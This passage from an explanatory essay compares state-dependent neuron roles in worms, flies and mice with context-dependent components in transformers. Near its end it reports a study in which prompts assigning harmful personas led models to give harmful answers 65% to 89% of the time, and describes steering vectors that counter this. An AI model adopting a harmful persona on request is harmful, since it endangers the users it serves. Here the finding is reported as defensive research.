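Here n(t) is the neuron's predicted activity, b is its baseline, and v, h and p are velocity, head bending and feeding. The weights c₁, c₂ and c₃ describe how strongly activity follows each behaviour. R has different values for forward and reverse movement, so predicted activity can follow head bending in one direction of travel but not the other. The number s determines how much past activity carries over. When s = 0, predicted activity depends only on current behaviour. When s = 9, 90% of the departure from baseline carries over to the next time step.

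About 59% of the recorded neurons encoded at least one of the three behaviours, meaning that their activity was reliably related to it. Some neurons reflected roughly the past second of behaviour, and others the past half-minute or more. The researchers also recorded 40 worms with colour-coded neurons and obtained data on 78 of the 80 classes of neuron in the head.

To see whether these relationships were stable, they fitted the model separately to the first and second halves of each recording. Of the neurons that encoded behaviour, 31% changed how they encoded it. In the colour-coded worms the figure was 24%. Some neurons began or stopped following a behaviour, some switched from following one behaviour to following another, and some followed the same behaviour in a different way. In many of the recordings a large group of neurons changed at almost the same moment, and more neurons changed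 when the worm's behaviour changed more.

The study's summary figure of about 30% refers to neurons that encode behaviour, so the share of all recorded neurons is closer to a fifth. The figure also describes change over time, and in most of these recordings the researchers did not deliberately change the worm's state. When they did, with the heat pulse, 35% of the neurons changed their encoding at that point, compared with 24% in worms that received no heat. On those figures, the pulse caused about a third of the changes that followed it, and the rest may reflect states that nobody measured.

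### What a change in encoding shows

Atanas and colleagues state explicitly that a neuron can encode a behavior without causing it. A neuron may be active during forward crawling because it drives the crawling, because it receives a copy of the command that drives it, or because it senses the body's movement. A linear model trained on the recordings could estimate how fast a worm had been moving up to 20 seconds earlier but could not predict its future speed. This is what one would expect if much of the activity reflected what the worm had already done.

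A change in encoding is also ambiguous. If a hormone silenced M, the neuron that pulls the hypothetical slug back, R would still double the salt signal. But R's activity would no longer be correlated with pulling back, so a model like the one above would show a change in R's encoding even though the gating happened downstream, in M.

Something similar may have happened after the heat pulse. Before the pulse, bursts of activity in four neurons (MC, M3, M4 and AIN) accompanied bouts of feeding. Afterwards the bursts still occurred, but the worm didn't feed. Two other neurons, MI and M1, became persistently more active, and Atanas and colleagues suggest that they may have blocked feeding. If so, the four neurons may have kept their role while MI and M1 prevented their activity from having its usual effect.

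Settling this requires intervening in both states. Silencing M4 or MC reduced feeding, and stimulating a neuron associated with reversing made worms reverse, so at least some of the correlations are causal. The missing experiment is to stimulate the feeding neurons after the heat pulse, with and without MI and M1 silenced. If feeding returned only when MI and M1 were silenced, this would be a case of gating.

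Kramer, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural sequences underlying directed turning in Caenorhabditis elegans*, combined recording and intervention to study a faster behaviour, the turns a worm makes to correct its course towards or away from a smell. During these turns, particular neurons become active in a fixed order. According to Technology Networks' *How neural circuits turn smells into movement*, removing the modulator tyramine from one neuron, RIM, largely disrupted both the navigation and the order of activity. The turns are much briefer than an internal state, but the experiment shows that tyramine helps to produce the sequence.

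### Why a starved worm ignores temperature

Hunger is a harder case because the worm behaves as if its temperature circuit had stopped working. Takeishi and colleagues found that starved worms stopped seeking their usual temperature. On a surface that was too warm, fed worms turned less often when heading towards the cooler side, and after a turn they tended to set off in a cooler direction. Starved worms did neither, although they crawled about as fast. Eating bacteria, even dead ones, restored the behaviour, but smelling them didn't, so the difference came from the worm's internal condition rather than a missing smell.

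The core circuit for this behaviour consists of AFD, the main temperature-sensing neuron, and AIY, its main target. When the researchers slowly warmed the worms, both neurons responded in nearly the same way in starved worms as in fed ones. AFD did start responding at a slightly lower temperature in starved worms, but shifts of about that size haven't disrupted the behaviour in other experiments.

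The important change was in AWC, a neuron better known for detecting odours. It rarely responded to warming in fed worms but responded more often, and for longer, in starved ones. AWC inhibits AIA, which can also promote roaming or dwelling. In fed worms on the temperature gradient, AIA's steady activity suppresses reversals and turns. When AWC inhibits AIA, the worm turns at times unrelated to temperature, and these turns mask the steering by AFD and AIY.

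Takeishi and colleagues tested this explanation at several points:

- Silencing AWC during the temperature test restored normal steering in starved worms. Silencing it only during the preceding three hours without food did not.
- Preventing AWC from releasing its transmitter, glutamate, also restored the steering.
- Activating AIA restored steering in starved worms, and silencing AIA abolished it in fed ones.

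Starved worms could steer as soon as AWC was silent, so the core circuit must still have worked. Starvation therefore gated the circuit without changing the roles of AFD and AIY. The static claim that these neurons steer the worm by temperature can stand with an added condition, that AWC isn't suppressing AIA.

The experiment also shows how relying on recordings can mislead. Silencing another neuron, AIZ, in fed worms left their steering intact, even though AIZ became less active in starved worms just as AIA did. Recordings alone would have made AIZ look like an equally good explanation.

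The hunger signal comes from the gut. Starved worms steered normally when the researchers deleted the gene for INS-1, a peptide related to insulin, from the gut alone. Hunger's effect on steering also required a protein in AWC called DAF-16, which controls gene activity. The worm's wiring diagram includes the synapses between AWC and AIA, the route by which hunger masks the steering, but it can't show when that route is in use because it leaves out the gut.

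Whether hunger gives AWC a new role depends on how that role is described. AWC contributes little to temperature steering in fed worms and disrupts it in starved ones, which one could call a new role. Under either description, AWC inhibits AIA through the same transmitter, and hunger makes AWC respond more to warming. The result may not extend to movement towards warmth, because Takeishi and colleagues mainly studied movement towards cooler temperatures. Hunger also disrupts movement towards warmth, and for this they cite evidence that starvation may alter the timing between AFD and AIY.

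### Models whose connections vary with time

To describe effects that reverse between states, a modeller can let the table of connection strengths change from moment to moment. Yezerets, Mudrik and Charles (2025), in *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity*, did this with recordings of worm brains. They first summarised the recorded activity y(t) by a smaller set of patterns x(t), in which groups of neurons are active together:

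y(t) = D·x(t)

The table D, which says how much each neuron takes part in each pattern, stays fixed for a given worm. The patterns then influence one another through a table F that can change:

x(t) = F(t)·x(t−1), where F(t) = c₁(t)·f₁ + c₂(t)·f₂ + … + c₁₀(t)·f₁₀.

Each f is a fixed table of interactions, and each c sets how much of that table the model uses at a given moment. Suppose pattern A raises pattern B by 1 in table f₁ and lowers it by 1 in table f₂. Then A excites B when c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0, inhibits B when those values are swapped, and has no net effect on B when both are 0.5. The model represents a gradual change of state as a gradual change in the c's.

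Earlier models of this kind usually put the whole network into one state at a time and switched abruptly between states. The newer approach allows processes to overlap, such as adapting to a change in oxygen while crawling back and forth. Yezerets and colleagues found that some neurons were similarly active during different behaviours, but their inferred connections with the rest of the network differed. This difference would not show up in activity levels alone. The reconstructions from their models of individual worms accounted for 70% to 86% of the variation in the recordings.

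The model fits well partly because its coefficients can change at every time step. The connections are also inferred from correlations, not from stimulating one neuron and measuring how another responds. If an unrecorded neuron or a peptide from the gut starts driving two neurons at once, the model may show a stronger connection between them when there is none. Repeating the signal propagation atlas's stimulations in fed and starved worms would show whether the inferred changes are real.

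Even a correct time-varying model would be only part of a state-dependent explanation. It would describe how interactions change, but none of its terms represents serotonin, PDF or INS-1. For the starved worm, it could show that the coefficients changed but not why. Researchers found the cause by deleting a gene in the gut.

### Splitting one state into several

Work on unpleasant stimuli suggests that the single quantity s used so far to describe the state, with values such as "fed" and "starved", can be too simple, because the same experience can weaken one response and strengthen another. *Habituation as an adaptive shift in response strategy mediated by neuropeptides* reports that after repeated activation of ASH, a neuron that detects harmful stimuli, worms became less likely to reverse in response but crawled more. PDF signalling contributed to both changes.

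*Deconstructing a behavioral state* (Baskoylu, Kundra and colleagues, June 2026) identified neurons that control separate features of such a state. Worms that encounter several unpleasant stimuli over a few minutes enter a state whose strength depends on their amount of exposure. Brain-wide recordings revealed a set of integrators, neurons whose activity adds up recent unpleasant stimuli over seconds to minutes. Interfering with these neurons showed that the state depends on them and that they control different parts of it, including changes in crawling speed and a stronger response to the next unpleasant stimulus. The integrators work in parallel, sustain their activity by different mechanisms and use different transmitters.

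The worm's behaviour as a whole would still pass all the tests for an internal state. But its behaviours may change together mainly because the same events trigger several integrators, rather than because one central variable controls them all. The state would then be a list, s = (s₁, s₂, …), with different neurons or behaviours depending on different entries.

The difference would show in how the state ends. Suppose one integrator's activity decays with a time constant of 10 seconds and another's decays with a time constant of 300 seconds. A minute after the last stimulus, the first would have fallen to e^(−6), or about 0.2% of its peak, while the second would still be at e^(−0.2), or 82%. If the first controlled speed and the second controlled sensitivity, the worm would be crawling normally but would still react strongly to another unpleasant stimulus. An observer who measured only speed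 would conclude that the state was over.

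## Internal states in flies and mammals

In the starved worm, a hormone from the gut changed one sensory neuron and left the temperature circuit intact. Hunger works in a similar way in the fruit fly, whose brain has over 400 times as many neurons as the worm's whole nervous system. In mice, a state such as thirst changes activity in every region researchers have examined, which makes it much harder to tell whether a particular neuron has a new role.

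### How hunger changes a fly's sense of smell

Neurons in a fly's antennae detect odours. All those with the same type of odour receptor send their signals to the same glomerulus, a small ball of synapses in the brain. In *Presynaptic Facilitation by Neuropeptide Signaling Mediates Odor-Driven Food Search* (2011), Root, Ko and colleagues measured how five glomeruli responded to cider vinegar. In flies that had gone 17 to 24 hours without food, three glomeruli responded more strongly than in fed flies and two more weakly.

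Hunger probably had no direct effect on the two glomeruli that weakened, because it made no difference to them when odours activated only one or two glomeruli at a time. The most likely explanation is that vinegar activates all five together, and the three stronger ones then inhibit the other two more, changing only the input those two receive.

The increase in the other three starts when insulin falls in a fly that has gone without food. Insulin normally limits how much the smell neurons make of the receptor for a peptide called short neuropeptide F (sNPF). In starved flies, messenger RNA for this receptor rose about fourfold, while messenger RNA for the peptide stayed the same. The smell neurons also release sNPF, which acts back on them. With more receptors, their terminals become more active each time they fire, and the next neurons receive a stronger signal.

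Root and colleagues tested the steps separately. Adding sNPF increased activity in the terminals of smell neurons in starved flies but not in fed ones, which is consistent with fed flies having too few sNPF receptors. When starved flies had a permanently active insulin receptor in their smell neurons, those neurons didn't make the extra sNPF receptors, and the flies were slower to find food. Drugs that block insulin's pathway made fed flies search for food as if they were starved.

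The researchers put single flies in an arena six centimetres wide with a dab of vinegar in the middle, and timed how long each took to find it. Only one of the three strengthened glomeruli, DM1, affected the search. Starved flies took longer to find the vinegar when sNPF or its receptor was reduced in DM1's neurons, but the same change in the neurons of the other two had no effect. Fed flies with extra sNPF receptors in DM1's neurons searched like starved flies. So did fed flies whose DM1 neurons had a bacterial sodium channel that makes cells more excitable. That channel is unrelated to sNPF, so the search probably just depends on how strongly the neurons respond.

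This gating is graded, since DM1 signals vinegar whether the fly is fed or hungry, but hunger strengthens the signal. The fly's connectome would look the same in both states. A map of modulators based on gene expression, like the worm's, might differ between them, because hunger works here by changing which genes the neurons express.

Activity in another glomerulus, DM5, makes flies less attracted to strong vinegar, according to *Starvation promotes concerted modulation of appetitive olfactory behavior via parallel neuromodulatory circuits* (2015). Sayin, Boehm and colleagues (2018), in *Internal State Dependent Odor Processing and Perception*, explain that hunger reduces DM5's output through a different peptide, tachykinin, and that falling insulin again raises the level of the peptide's receptor. The fall in insulin that strengthens the first channel therefore also weakens DM5's output.

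These two pathways don't account for all of hunger's effects on smell. *The CCHamide 1 receptor modulates sensory perception and olfactory behavior* (2013) found that starved flies responded more strongly to every odour tested, including a repellent and a pheromone. Some of those odours act on neurons that don't produce sNPF. Sayin and colleagues describe a comparison of antennae from fed and starved flies. Of the receptors in the family that most modulators use, 34 were more common in the starved antennae and 11 were less common. The sNPF pathway is a well-tested explanation of why hungry flies find vinegar faster, but a full explanation of how hunger changes a fly's sense of smell would be much longer.

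### A switch that the wiring diagram contained

A male fruit fly often behaves as if it can't see a nearby female. Rockefeller University's *Identifying the spark of desire in fruit flies* describes how Hindmarsh Sten, Ruta and colleagues (2021) studied what changes when a male starts to court. They tethered males on an air-supported foam ball and projected a moving dot onto a screen around them. Males ignored the dot when it only moved from side to side. When it also came closer and moved away, as a real female would, about 20 neurons called P1 became active, and the male ran after the dot while extending its wings as if singing.

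The dot's movement changed the input, which can explain how courtship began. It can't explain the whole difference, because visual neurons called LC10a respond more to the same moving target while a male is courting. These neurons detect moving objects that look about as big as a nearby fly, and their signals guide the chase only when the male is aroused. Stimulating P1 also makes LC10a neurons more sensitive.

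When Hindmarsh Sten and colleagues did this work, there was no wiring diagram of a whole male brain to search for the gate. Schretter, Hindmarsh Sten and colleagues (2024) looked for a gate in the female connectome in *Social state alters vision using three circuit mechanisms in Drosophila*. Activating a small group of neurons called aIPg makes female flies attack each other, and the flies need vision to keep up the attack. Silencing LC10a reduced this aggression for as long as the silencing lasted, but silencing two other types of visual neuron that respond to small moving objects did not.

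The connectome contained a likely switch between two visual pathways. The neuron TuTuA_2 inhibits the output of LC10a, while TuTuA_1 inhibits the output of LC10c, which responds to different visual features. The aIPg neurons excite TuTuA_1 directly and inhibit TuTuA_2 through an intermediate cell. Activity in aIPg should therefore block LC10c's signals and let LC10a's through.

Recordings confirmed these effects of aIPg on the two TuTuA neurons, and activating TuTuA_2 made the females less aggressive. In tethered males, TuTuA_1 became more active and TuTuA_2 less active when a chase began, so the same switch may operate in courtship. Schretter and colleagues found that aIPg can strengthen LC10a's influence in two other ways, by exciting some of the cells that LC10a signals to and by removing inhibition from LC10a's inputs.

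This is the clearest example of gating among the fly cases. LC10a neurons detect a nearby fly in both states, and the state determines whether their signals reach the neurons that control movement. The example also complicates the argument against wiring diagrams, because the gate consists of ordinary synapses, and Schretter and colleagues doubt they could have found it efficiently without the connectome. This fits Bargmann's version of the argument, in which a wiring diagram already contains several circuits, better than Marder's, in which modulators build them. But the connectome still couldn't show whether the gate was open or closed in a living fly.

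Modulators also affect courtship. Greenin-Whitehead, Reynolds and colleagues (2024) found that a male fly will abandon courtship if it sees a threat early on, because visual neurons inhibit the courtship circuit through neurons that release serotonin. As courtship progresses, dopamine gradually gates out the threat.

P1 neurons can need a sensory cue to put a male into a lasting state of arousal. *Ecological cues orchestrate concerted courtship in a Drosophila host specialist* (2025) reports that stimulating P1 in a related species, *Drosophila erecta*, produces only brief courtship unless the male can smell vinegar. With the smell, courtship continues after the stimulation ends. Because the smell was present throughout, this is an effect of sensory input on what P1 can do. *Visual recognition of the anteroposterior female body axis drives spatial elements* (2026) reports that visually guided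 courtship depends on several separate groups of visual neurons, not only LC10a.

A wiring diagram can also show where a modulator is released without showing what it does. *Serotonergic modulation of swallowing in a complete fly vagus nerve connectome* (Schoofs, Miroschnikow and colleagues, 2024) maps every connection between a fly larva's gut and its brain. Serotonin neurons that reach the gut have release sites with no distinct receiving cell opposite them. It took other methods to find that nearby motor neurons have a serotonin receptor, and that serotonin makes a larger share of swallowing movements run to completion. The map did show that nearly 40% of the serotonin neurons' synaptic input comes from sensory neurons in and just beyond the oesophagus, so successful swallowing probably strengthens the swallowing that follows.

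### One set of neurons for three movements

The best candidate for role change in flies is pupal ecdysis, a sequence of movements that each fly performs once. It happens about 12 hours after the larva forms the hard case in which it becomes an adult. The animal first lifts its abdomen while contractions travel along alternate sides of its body. It then swings from side to side and pushes out its head. Finally, it stretches and squeezes, with both sides of its body moving together.

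The hormone ETH starts the sequence. Diao, Elliott and colleagues (2017), in *Neuromodulatory connectivity defines the structure of a behavioral neural network*, studied neurons that respond to ETH by releasing two more signals, CCAP and Bursicon. Activating these neurons for one minute cut the lifting short and started the swinging, followed by the final movements. Silencing them prolonged the lifting and prevented the other two stages.

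Bursicon acts on a large group of neurons in the nerve cord that have receptors for it. When Diao and colleagues silenced these neurons, the pupae never moved. The researchers then removed the nervous system from other pupae and added ETH to the dish. The Bursicon-sensitive neurons went through three phases of activity that lasted about as long as the three movements do in an intact animal. During the second phase, activity alternated between left and right, as the swings do, and late in the third phase both sides were active together. Sensory feedback can't have produced this pattern, because no body was attached.

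The same population therefore appears to take part in all three movements, with hormones determining which one it produces. It is less certain that individual neurons change their roles. A neuron's role would have changed if it helped to generate two different rhythms, as VD and LG do in the crab, but if each neuron worked in only one phase, the hormones would be gating different neurons.

Diao and colleagues looked at 95 small regions in one nervous system and found that some were active in one phase and others in two or three. But a region could contain more than one cell, and the researchers say they would need to observe and manipulate single neurons to settle the question.

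The experiments also show why removing a modulator is a different test from silencing the cells it acts on. Flies without the gene for CCAP perform the sequence fairly normally, but silencing the neurons with CCAP receptors severely disrupts it and kills the fly. Those neurons include motor neurons that the fly needs whether or not CCAP reaches them.

### Thirst across the mouse brain

In *Thirst regulates motivated behavior through modulation of brainwide neural population dynamics*, Allen, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained thirsty mice to lick a spout for water after one odour and to ignore another. Each session continued until the mouse had drunk enough to stop responding, which took 226 trials on average. The researchers then presented the odours several dozen more times. They recorded 23,881 neurons in 34 brain regions over 87 sessions with 21 mice.

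In a thirsty mouse, the water odour triggered activity in smell regions within about 150 milliseconds and in every recorded region within about 300. The mouse didn't start licking until about 860 milliseconds, so licking can't have caused the early spread. In a sated mouse, the same odour produced a smaller response that soon died away. Thirst also affected the baseline firing of 35% of the neurons before the odour arrived. Of these, 3,811 fired more after the mouse had drunk enough and 4,584 fired less, so thirst doesn't simply increase activity overall.

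The sated trials always came last, when the mouse might also have been tired, which weakens this comparison. In another experiment, which largely addresses this problem, the researchers used light to activate thirst neurons in the hypothalamus of sated mice. The mice started responding again, and activity across the brain, both before and after the odour, returned to the pattern seen in thirst. So activating these neurons can restore much of the thirst state, even late in a session.

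Allen and colleagues describe the effect as gating, which fits the brain as a whole because the same odour signal spreads in one state and fades in the other. They suggest that thirst sets the "initial conditions", the activity from which the brain's response begins. The self-exciting unit from the model of modulation illustrates the idea. With the same connection and a gain of 2 in both cases, activity that starts at +0.1 climbs to about +0.96, while activity that starts at −0.1 falls to about −0.96.

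If thirst works like this, a neuron may respond differently only because the neurons that drive it do. To find out whether the neuron itself had changed, researchers would have to give it the same input in both states. Recordings of ordinary behaviour don't control the input, so researchers can't use them to tell whether a single neuron's role has changed or only its input.

The effects of stimulating hunger and thirst neurons also differ in how long they last. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (2016), stimulating one group of thirst neurons while water was available made mice lick 508 times on average, compared with three times for controls. Stimulating the same neurons for an hour before the mice had water didn't affect how much they drank later, so artificial thirst seems to depend on continued activity in these neurons. The effect of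 stimulating hunger neurons, by contrast, outlasted the stimulation.

Knowing an animal's needs isn't always enough to predict its behaviour. *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* (2023) studied mice that were both hungry and thirsty. The mice chose between food and water partly at random, but tended to persist with one before switching. Some neurons showed lasting differences in activity depending on which the mouse chose. In the notation used earlier, s would have to include the animal's current goal as well as its need for food and water.

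### Arousal and the locus coeruleus

Most of the brain's noradrenaline comes from the locus coeruleus, a tiny region deep in the brain. The Picower Institute at MIT describes experiments from Mriganka Sur's laboratory suggesting that this region has a more complicated role than producing general arousal, as neuroscientists traditionally described it. Mice learned to push a lever after a high tone for a reward, and got an irritating puff of air if they pushed it after a low one. The louder the high tone, the more noradrenaline reached the motor cortex before the push. After the push, noradrenaline surged in the prefrontal cortex if the result was surprising, and most of all if the mouse had made a mistake.

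The statement that the locus coeruleus raises arousal is therefore incomplete at best. But the experiments don't show that any of its neurons change roles. A louder tone is a different input, and so is an unexpected puff of air. Different neurons may also do different jobs. Another group at the institute found that separate pathways from the locus coeruleus to two parts of the prefrontal cortex help mice control impulses and ignore distractions.

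A study by Gloria Choi and colleagues, which the institute also describes, shows that a modulator's involvement doesn't prove that an internal state has changed. Male mice avoid mating with females that smell ill, and this depends on neurons in the cortical amygdala that release a peptide called TRH as well as their ordinary transmitter. Silencing these neurons made males mate with ill-smelling females, and stimulating them stopped males from mating with healthy ones. Males normally treat the two females differently because they smell different, so the change is in the input, even though the response requires a neuropeptide.

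Arousal is also difficult to measure. Researchers can control how much water a mouse has had, but they usually infer arousal from its pupil size or from whether it is running. Pupils also react to light, and running changes what a mouse sees and feels. A neuron that responds differently when the mouse runs may be in a different state or just receiving different input.

### Aggression that outlasts its trigger

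A male mouse can remain aggressive for minutes after meeting a rival. In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* (2023), Nair and colleagues recorded neurons in a part of the hypothalamus that controls attack. They fitted a model to the recordings and found one pattern of activity that rose as encounters became more aggressive and faded only slowly. A line attractor is a system that can hold its activity at any of a continuous range of levels, whereas the self-exciting unit at high gain can hold only two. A simple version is

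τ·dx/dt = −(1 − w)x + u,

where x is the activity, u the input, w the strength of the feedback and τ the time constant without feedback. When the input stops, x decays with a time constant of τ/(1 − w). If τ is 0.1 seconds and there is no feedback, the activity is almost gone after half a second. With w = 0.999, the time constant is 100 seconds, and the activity reflects how much provocation there has been over the past few minutes.

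Neuropeptides seem to provide some of this persistence. In *A line attractor encoding a persistent internal state requires neuropeptide signaling* (2024), Mountoufaris and colleagues disrupted the receptors for oxytocin and vasopressin in these neurons in adult mice. The mice attacked less, the persistent activity shrank and the line attractor disappeared. Yet the neurons' overall activity and their responses to particular animals and behaviours changed only slightly.

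Of the mouse cases, this one comes closest to role change. The population accumulates recent provocation when the peptides are present, but mostly responds to current events without them. However, the researchers compared normal mice with altered ones, so they didn't show that a mouse's own peptide levels switch the attractor on and off. The attractor is also a feature of a model fitted to a sample of neurons, so unrecorded cells could supply part of the persistence.

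That last problem affects nearly all the evidence from mammals. A mouse brain has roughly 70 million neurons. Even the large thirst study recorded only about 0.03% of them, and only about 255 at any one time. Researchers have mapped synapses in parts of the mouse brain, including about a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, but these maps don't cover the routes by which thirst spreads. In the worm and the fly, researchers can compare a neuron's behaviour with what its wiring predicts, but they have no such prediction for most neurons in the thirst study.

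### Why sudden silencing can mislead

Most of these conclusions depend on experiments in which researchers switched neurons on or off. Otchy and colleagues (2015) found that the results of such experiments can depend on how suddenly the researchers do this. Temporarily silencing the motor cortex of rats severely disrupted a learned pattern of movement, although rats recover the same skill after permanent damage to that area. Zebra finches sang badly when the researchers silenced a region called Nif, but finches recovered their song within days after the region was destroyed. Ruth Williams, in *Complications of Brain Manipulations* (2015), calls these disruptions off-target effects.

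In the finches, the song was disrupted because the next region in line suddenly lost its normal input from Nif. This upset the region's activity, which recovered over the same few days as the song. In the slug, suppose a fourth neuron, T, always sends M a signal of 2, and M pulls the slug back when its total input is above 7. On salty ground R sends 6, so the total is 8 and the slug pulls back. Silencing T lowers the total to 6, so the slug stays put, and T looks like part of the salt circuit even though its signal has nothing to do with salt. If M adjusts over several days until an input of 5 is enough, the slug pulls back again without T.

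Permanent damage does not always give the right answer either. An animal may recover because the damaged area never did the job, or because another area took over, much as backup heads do in GPT-2. Südhof (2015), in *Experimental mismatch in neural circuits*, says the finding raises new questions about how best to analyse circuits. Karl Deisseroth, who helped to pioneer the control of neurons with light and later co-led the thirst study, was not surprised by the finding. Reardon (2015), in *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, reports that Deisseroth thinks the brain works on several timescales, so any one manipulation may reveal only part of its activity.

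The result weakens some of the cases more than others. The explanation of hunger in flies is fairly secure because long-lasting genetic changes and drugs given overnight point to the same pathway. The evidence for the switch in aggressive females relies more on silencing and activating neurons for 30 seconds at a time, and silencing TuTuA_1 reduced aggression only briefly. That could mean the other two routes soon compensated, or that the initial effect was partly a reaction to the sudden change. In the thirst study, light probably made the hypothalamic neurons fire more uniformly than real thirst does. But Allen and colleagues compared the result with natural thirst in the same task, and the close match makes it unlikely that they were mainly seeing a side effect.

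## What could play the part of a neuromodulator in a language model

To see how far the comparison between a brain and a language model holds, it helps to write both as equations. A brain's activity follows something like

dn/dt = F(n, x; W, m),

where n is the activity of all the neurons, x is the input from the senses, W is the wiring and m is the chemical state, meaning which modulators are present and how strongly each cell responds to them. In the earlier notation r = g(W, s), the state s that sets the neurons' roles includes m. A connectome supplies W but not m. Nobody can calculate m from W and the current input either, because it depends on when the animal last ate and much else.

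A transformer computes

y = f(x; W),

where x is the whole text so far, W is the weights and y is the set of scores for the next token. There is no m. Anything one might call the model's state is either in the text or in activations that the model computes from the text. Software often stores some of these activations to save time, but it could throw them away and compute them again. Users may not see all of x, since developers often put instructions before the conversation, but those instructions are still text.

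Two worms with the same wiring on the same surface can behave differently because one is hungry. A language model's scores, however, depend only on its weights and the text it processes, apart from rounding errors. A full description of the weights therefore covers every possible text.

But nobody can use billions of weights as an explanation, so researchers rely on short ones, such as "this head copies names", drawn from a limited set of prompts. A short explanation can fail because it may depend on a condition that all those prompts happened to meet, just as an explanation drawn from fed worms may not hold for hungry ones. The missing condition is easier to look for in a model than in a worm, because it must be somewhere in the text and researchers can rerun the model as often as they like.

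### How fixed weights give variable connections

Fixed weights don't mean that one part of a model always affects another equally. Many recent models have gated MLP units, which multiply together two numbers computed from the residual stream. Suppose a unit's output is

t × sigmoid(4c),

where t is the feature that the unit passes on, c is a feature of the context, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which always lies between 0 and 1. When c = +1, the unit passes on 98% of t. When c = −1, it passes on 2%. The effective connection from t to the output is about 55 times stronger in the first context, although no weight has changed.

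This is gating, but two gates can do more. Suppose a second unit outputs t × sigmoid(−4c), and the next layer subtracts it from the first. The result is

t × [sigmoid(4c) − sigmoid(−4c)] = t × tanh(2c).

Raising t by 1 now raises the result by 0.96 when c = +1 and lowers it by 0.96 when c = −1. Each unit only opens or closes, but the effect of t reverses, so a change that looks like gating in each unit can look like a change of role in the pair.

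The text can also change connections through attention. For each earlier position, an attention head computes a score from that position's "key" vector and the current position's "query" vector, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. If two earlier positions score 2 and 0, the head takes 88% from the first and 12% from the second. A different word earlier in the prompt could change the query so that the scores become 0 and 2, swapping the shares.

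Some researchers describe the effect of context as a temporary change in the network's weights. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, review networks in which the input sets "fast weights" that serve as short-term memory, and relate them to transformers and to changes in synapses. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved more precisely that running a transformer block on a token with its context gives the same output as removing the context and changing the MLP's weights in a particular way. Suppose attention sends 2 to the MLP without the context and 5 with it, and the MLP multiplies its input by 3. With the context, the output is 3 × 5 = 15. Without the context, changing the weight to 7.5 gives the same output, because 7.5 × 2 = 15. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025)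 extends the result to full transformer blocks.

This is only a limited parallel to neuromodulation. Dherin and colleagues explain that the model never computes the changed weights, and that the equivalent change is different for each token. If attention sent 4 for another token without the context and 7 with it, the equivalent weight would be 5.25. By contrast, a hormone that strengthened a synapse would strengthen it for every signal that crossed it.

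*The Transformer Paradigm* (2026) suggests a different biological counterpart for gating and attention, the axo-axonic synapse, where one neuron contacts the output end of another and changes how strongly it transmits. Because these synapses connect particular cells, this comparison makes gating and attention more like the fly's switch between two visual pathways, which consists of ordinary synapses, than like hunger.

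### The same attention heads under two tasks

*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) tested whether effective connections change in real models. The prompts described which links were present among three points, A, B and C, and differed only in the question. One question was whether the links from A to B and from B to C were both present, and another was whether there was a direct link from A to C. Mohapatra and Bassett then nudged the output of one attention head by a fixed amount and measured how far the output of later parts moved, much as researchers measured responses to a laser for the worm atlas.

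In Falcon-H1-1.5B, changing the question from asking about the two-step path to asking about the direct link more than doubled one head's influence on a later head, from 0.011 to 0.024. The same head's influence on another head went from −0.015 to almost zero. The pattern of influence also changed in the four other models tested.

Mohapatra and Bassett then changed the task without changing the prompt. They calculated the average difference in early activations between questions asking whether "Fact 1" was true and questions asking whether "Fact 2" was true. When they added this difference to the activations on prompts that asked about Fact 1, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B answered about Fact 2. This happened on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed, while random edits changed no answers. One later attention head in Gemma switched almost entirely from responding to Fact 1 to responding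 to Fact 2.

That switch may only reflect a change in the head's input. The edit happened earlier in the model, and both before and after it, the head could be described as passing on whichever fact the question asks about. The changes in influence are harder to explain this way, because the researchers imposed the nudge themselves. But a nudge passes through many other parts before it reaches the later head, so the difference may lie in those parts. Mohapatra and Bassett suggest that a head's role depends on the state of the network that receives its output, as was true of the fly neuron DNa02. The heads they followed also had little effect individually, since restoring either one to its original output undid less than 2% of the edit's effect on the answer.

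An ordinary fact can have an effect similar to a change of task. Versions of Gemma and Qwen fine-tuned on these problems were asked whether two links were both present. The answer depended on the link being manipulated only when the other link was present. In that case, the same change to an earlier head produced a mean squared response in a later head 1.4 to 1.5 times larger than when the other link was absent.

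Such results depend on which heads, prompts and nudges the researchers choose. *A Path Already Walked*, a 2026 position paper, proposes borrowing methods from network neuroscience, which studies brains as graphs of nodes and connections. Researchers would first write a "graph contract" that specifies what the nodes are, how effects become connections, which prompts they used, what the graph should predict, and which randomised graphs they will compare it with. The randomised graphs serve the same purpose as the rewired connectomes in the fly-walking study. The paper reports no experiments, but it lists eight claims to test, such as that highly connected heads mainly connect to one another, and specifies what would count against each.

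The choice of prompts matters most for finding state-dependent roles. One measure in the paper squares the sensitivity of one part to another and averages it over prompts. In the pair of gated units, the sensitivity is +0.96 in one context and −0.96 in the other, so its square is 0.93 in both and the measure doesn't show the reversal. The paper does require researchers to declare how they treat positive and negative effects. The claim closest to neuromodulation is that stretches of text put a model's connections into recurring states, and the paper ranks it as exploratory.

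### Candidates for a modulator-like signal

The typical features of neuromodulators in animals give four tests for a counterpart in a language model: whether it acts broadly, persists, affects processing rather than content, and has a causal effect.

A system prompt, the text a developer puts before a conversation to set the model's behaviour, is an obvious candidate. The other candidates are directions in the model's activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how to find a persona vector by taking the average activations from responses that show a trait and subtracting the average from responses that don't. Adding the vector to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Researchers find emotion vectors in much the same way. A steering vector is any direction that researchers add to the activations to change behaviour.

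There is good evidence that these directions have causal effects. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles and compared their activations with those of the default assistant. The difference gave a direction running from the assistant to other characters. Prompts that assigned the models a harmful persona produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time. In two of the models, limiting how far the activations could move from the assistant end cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

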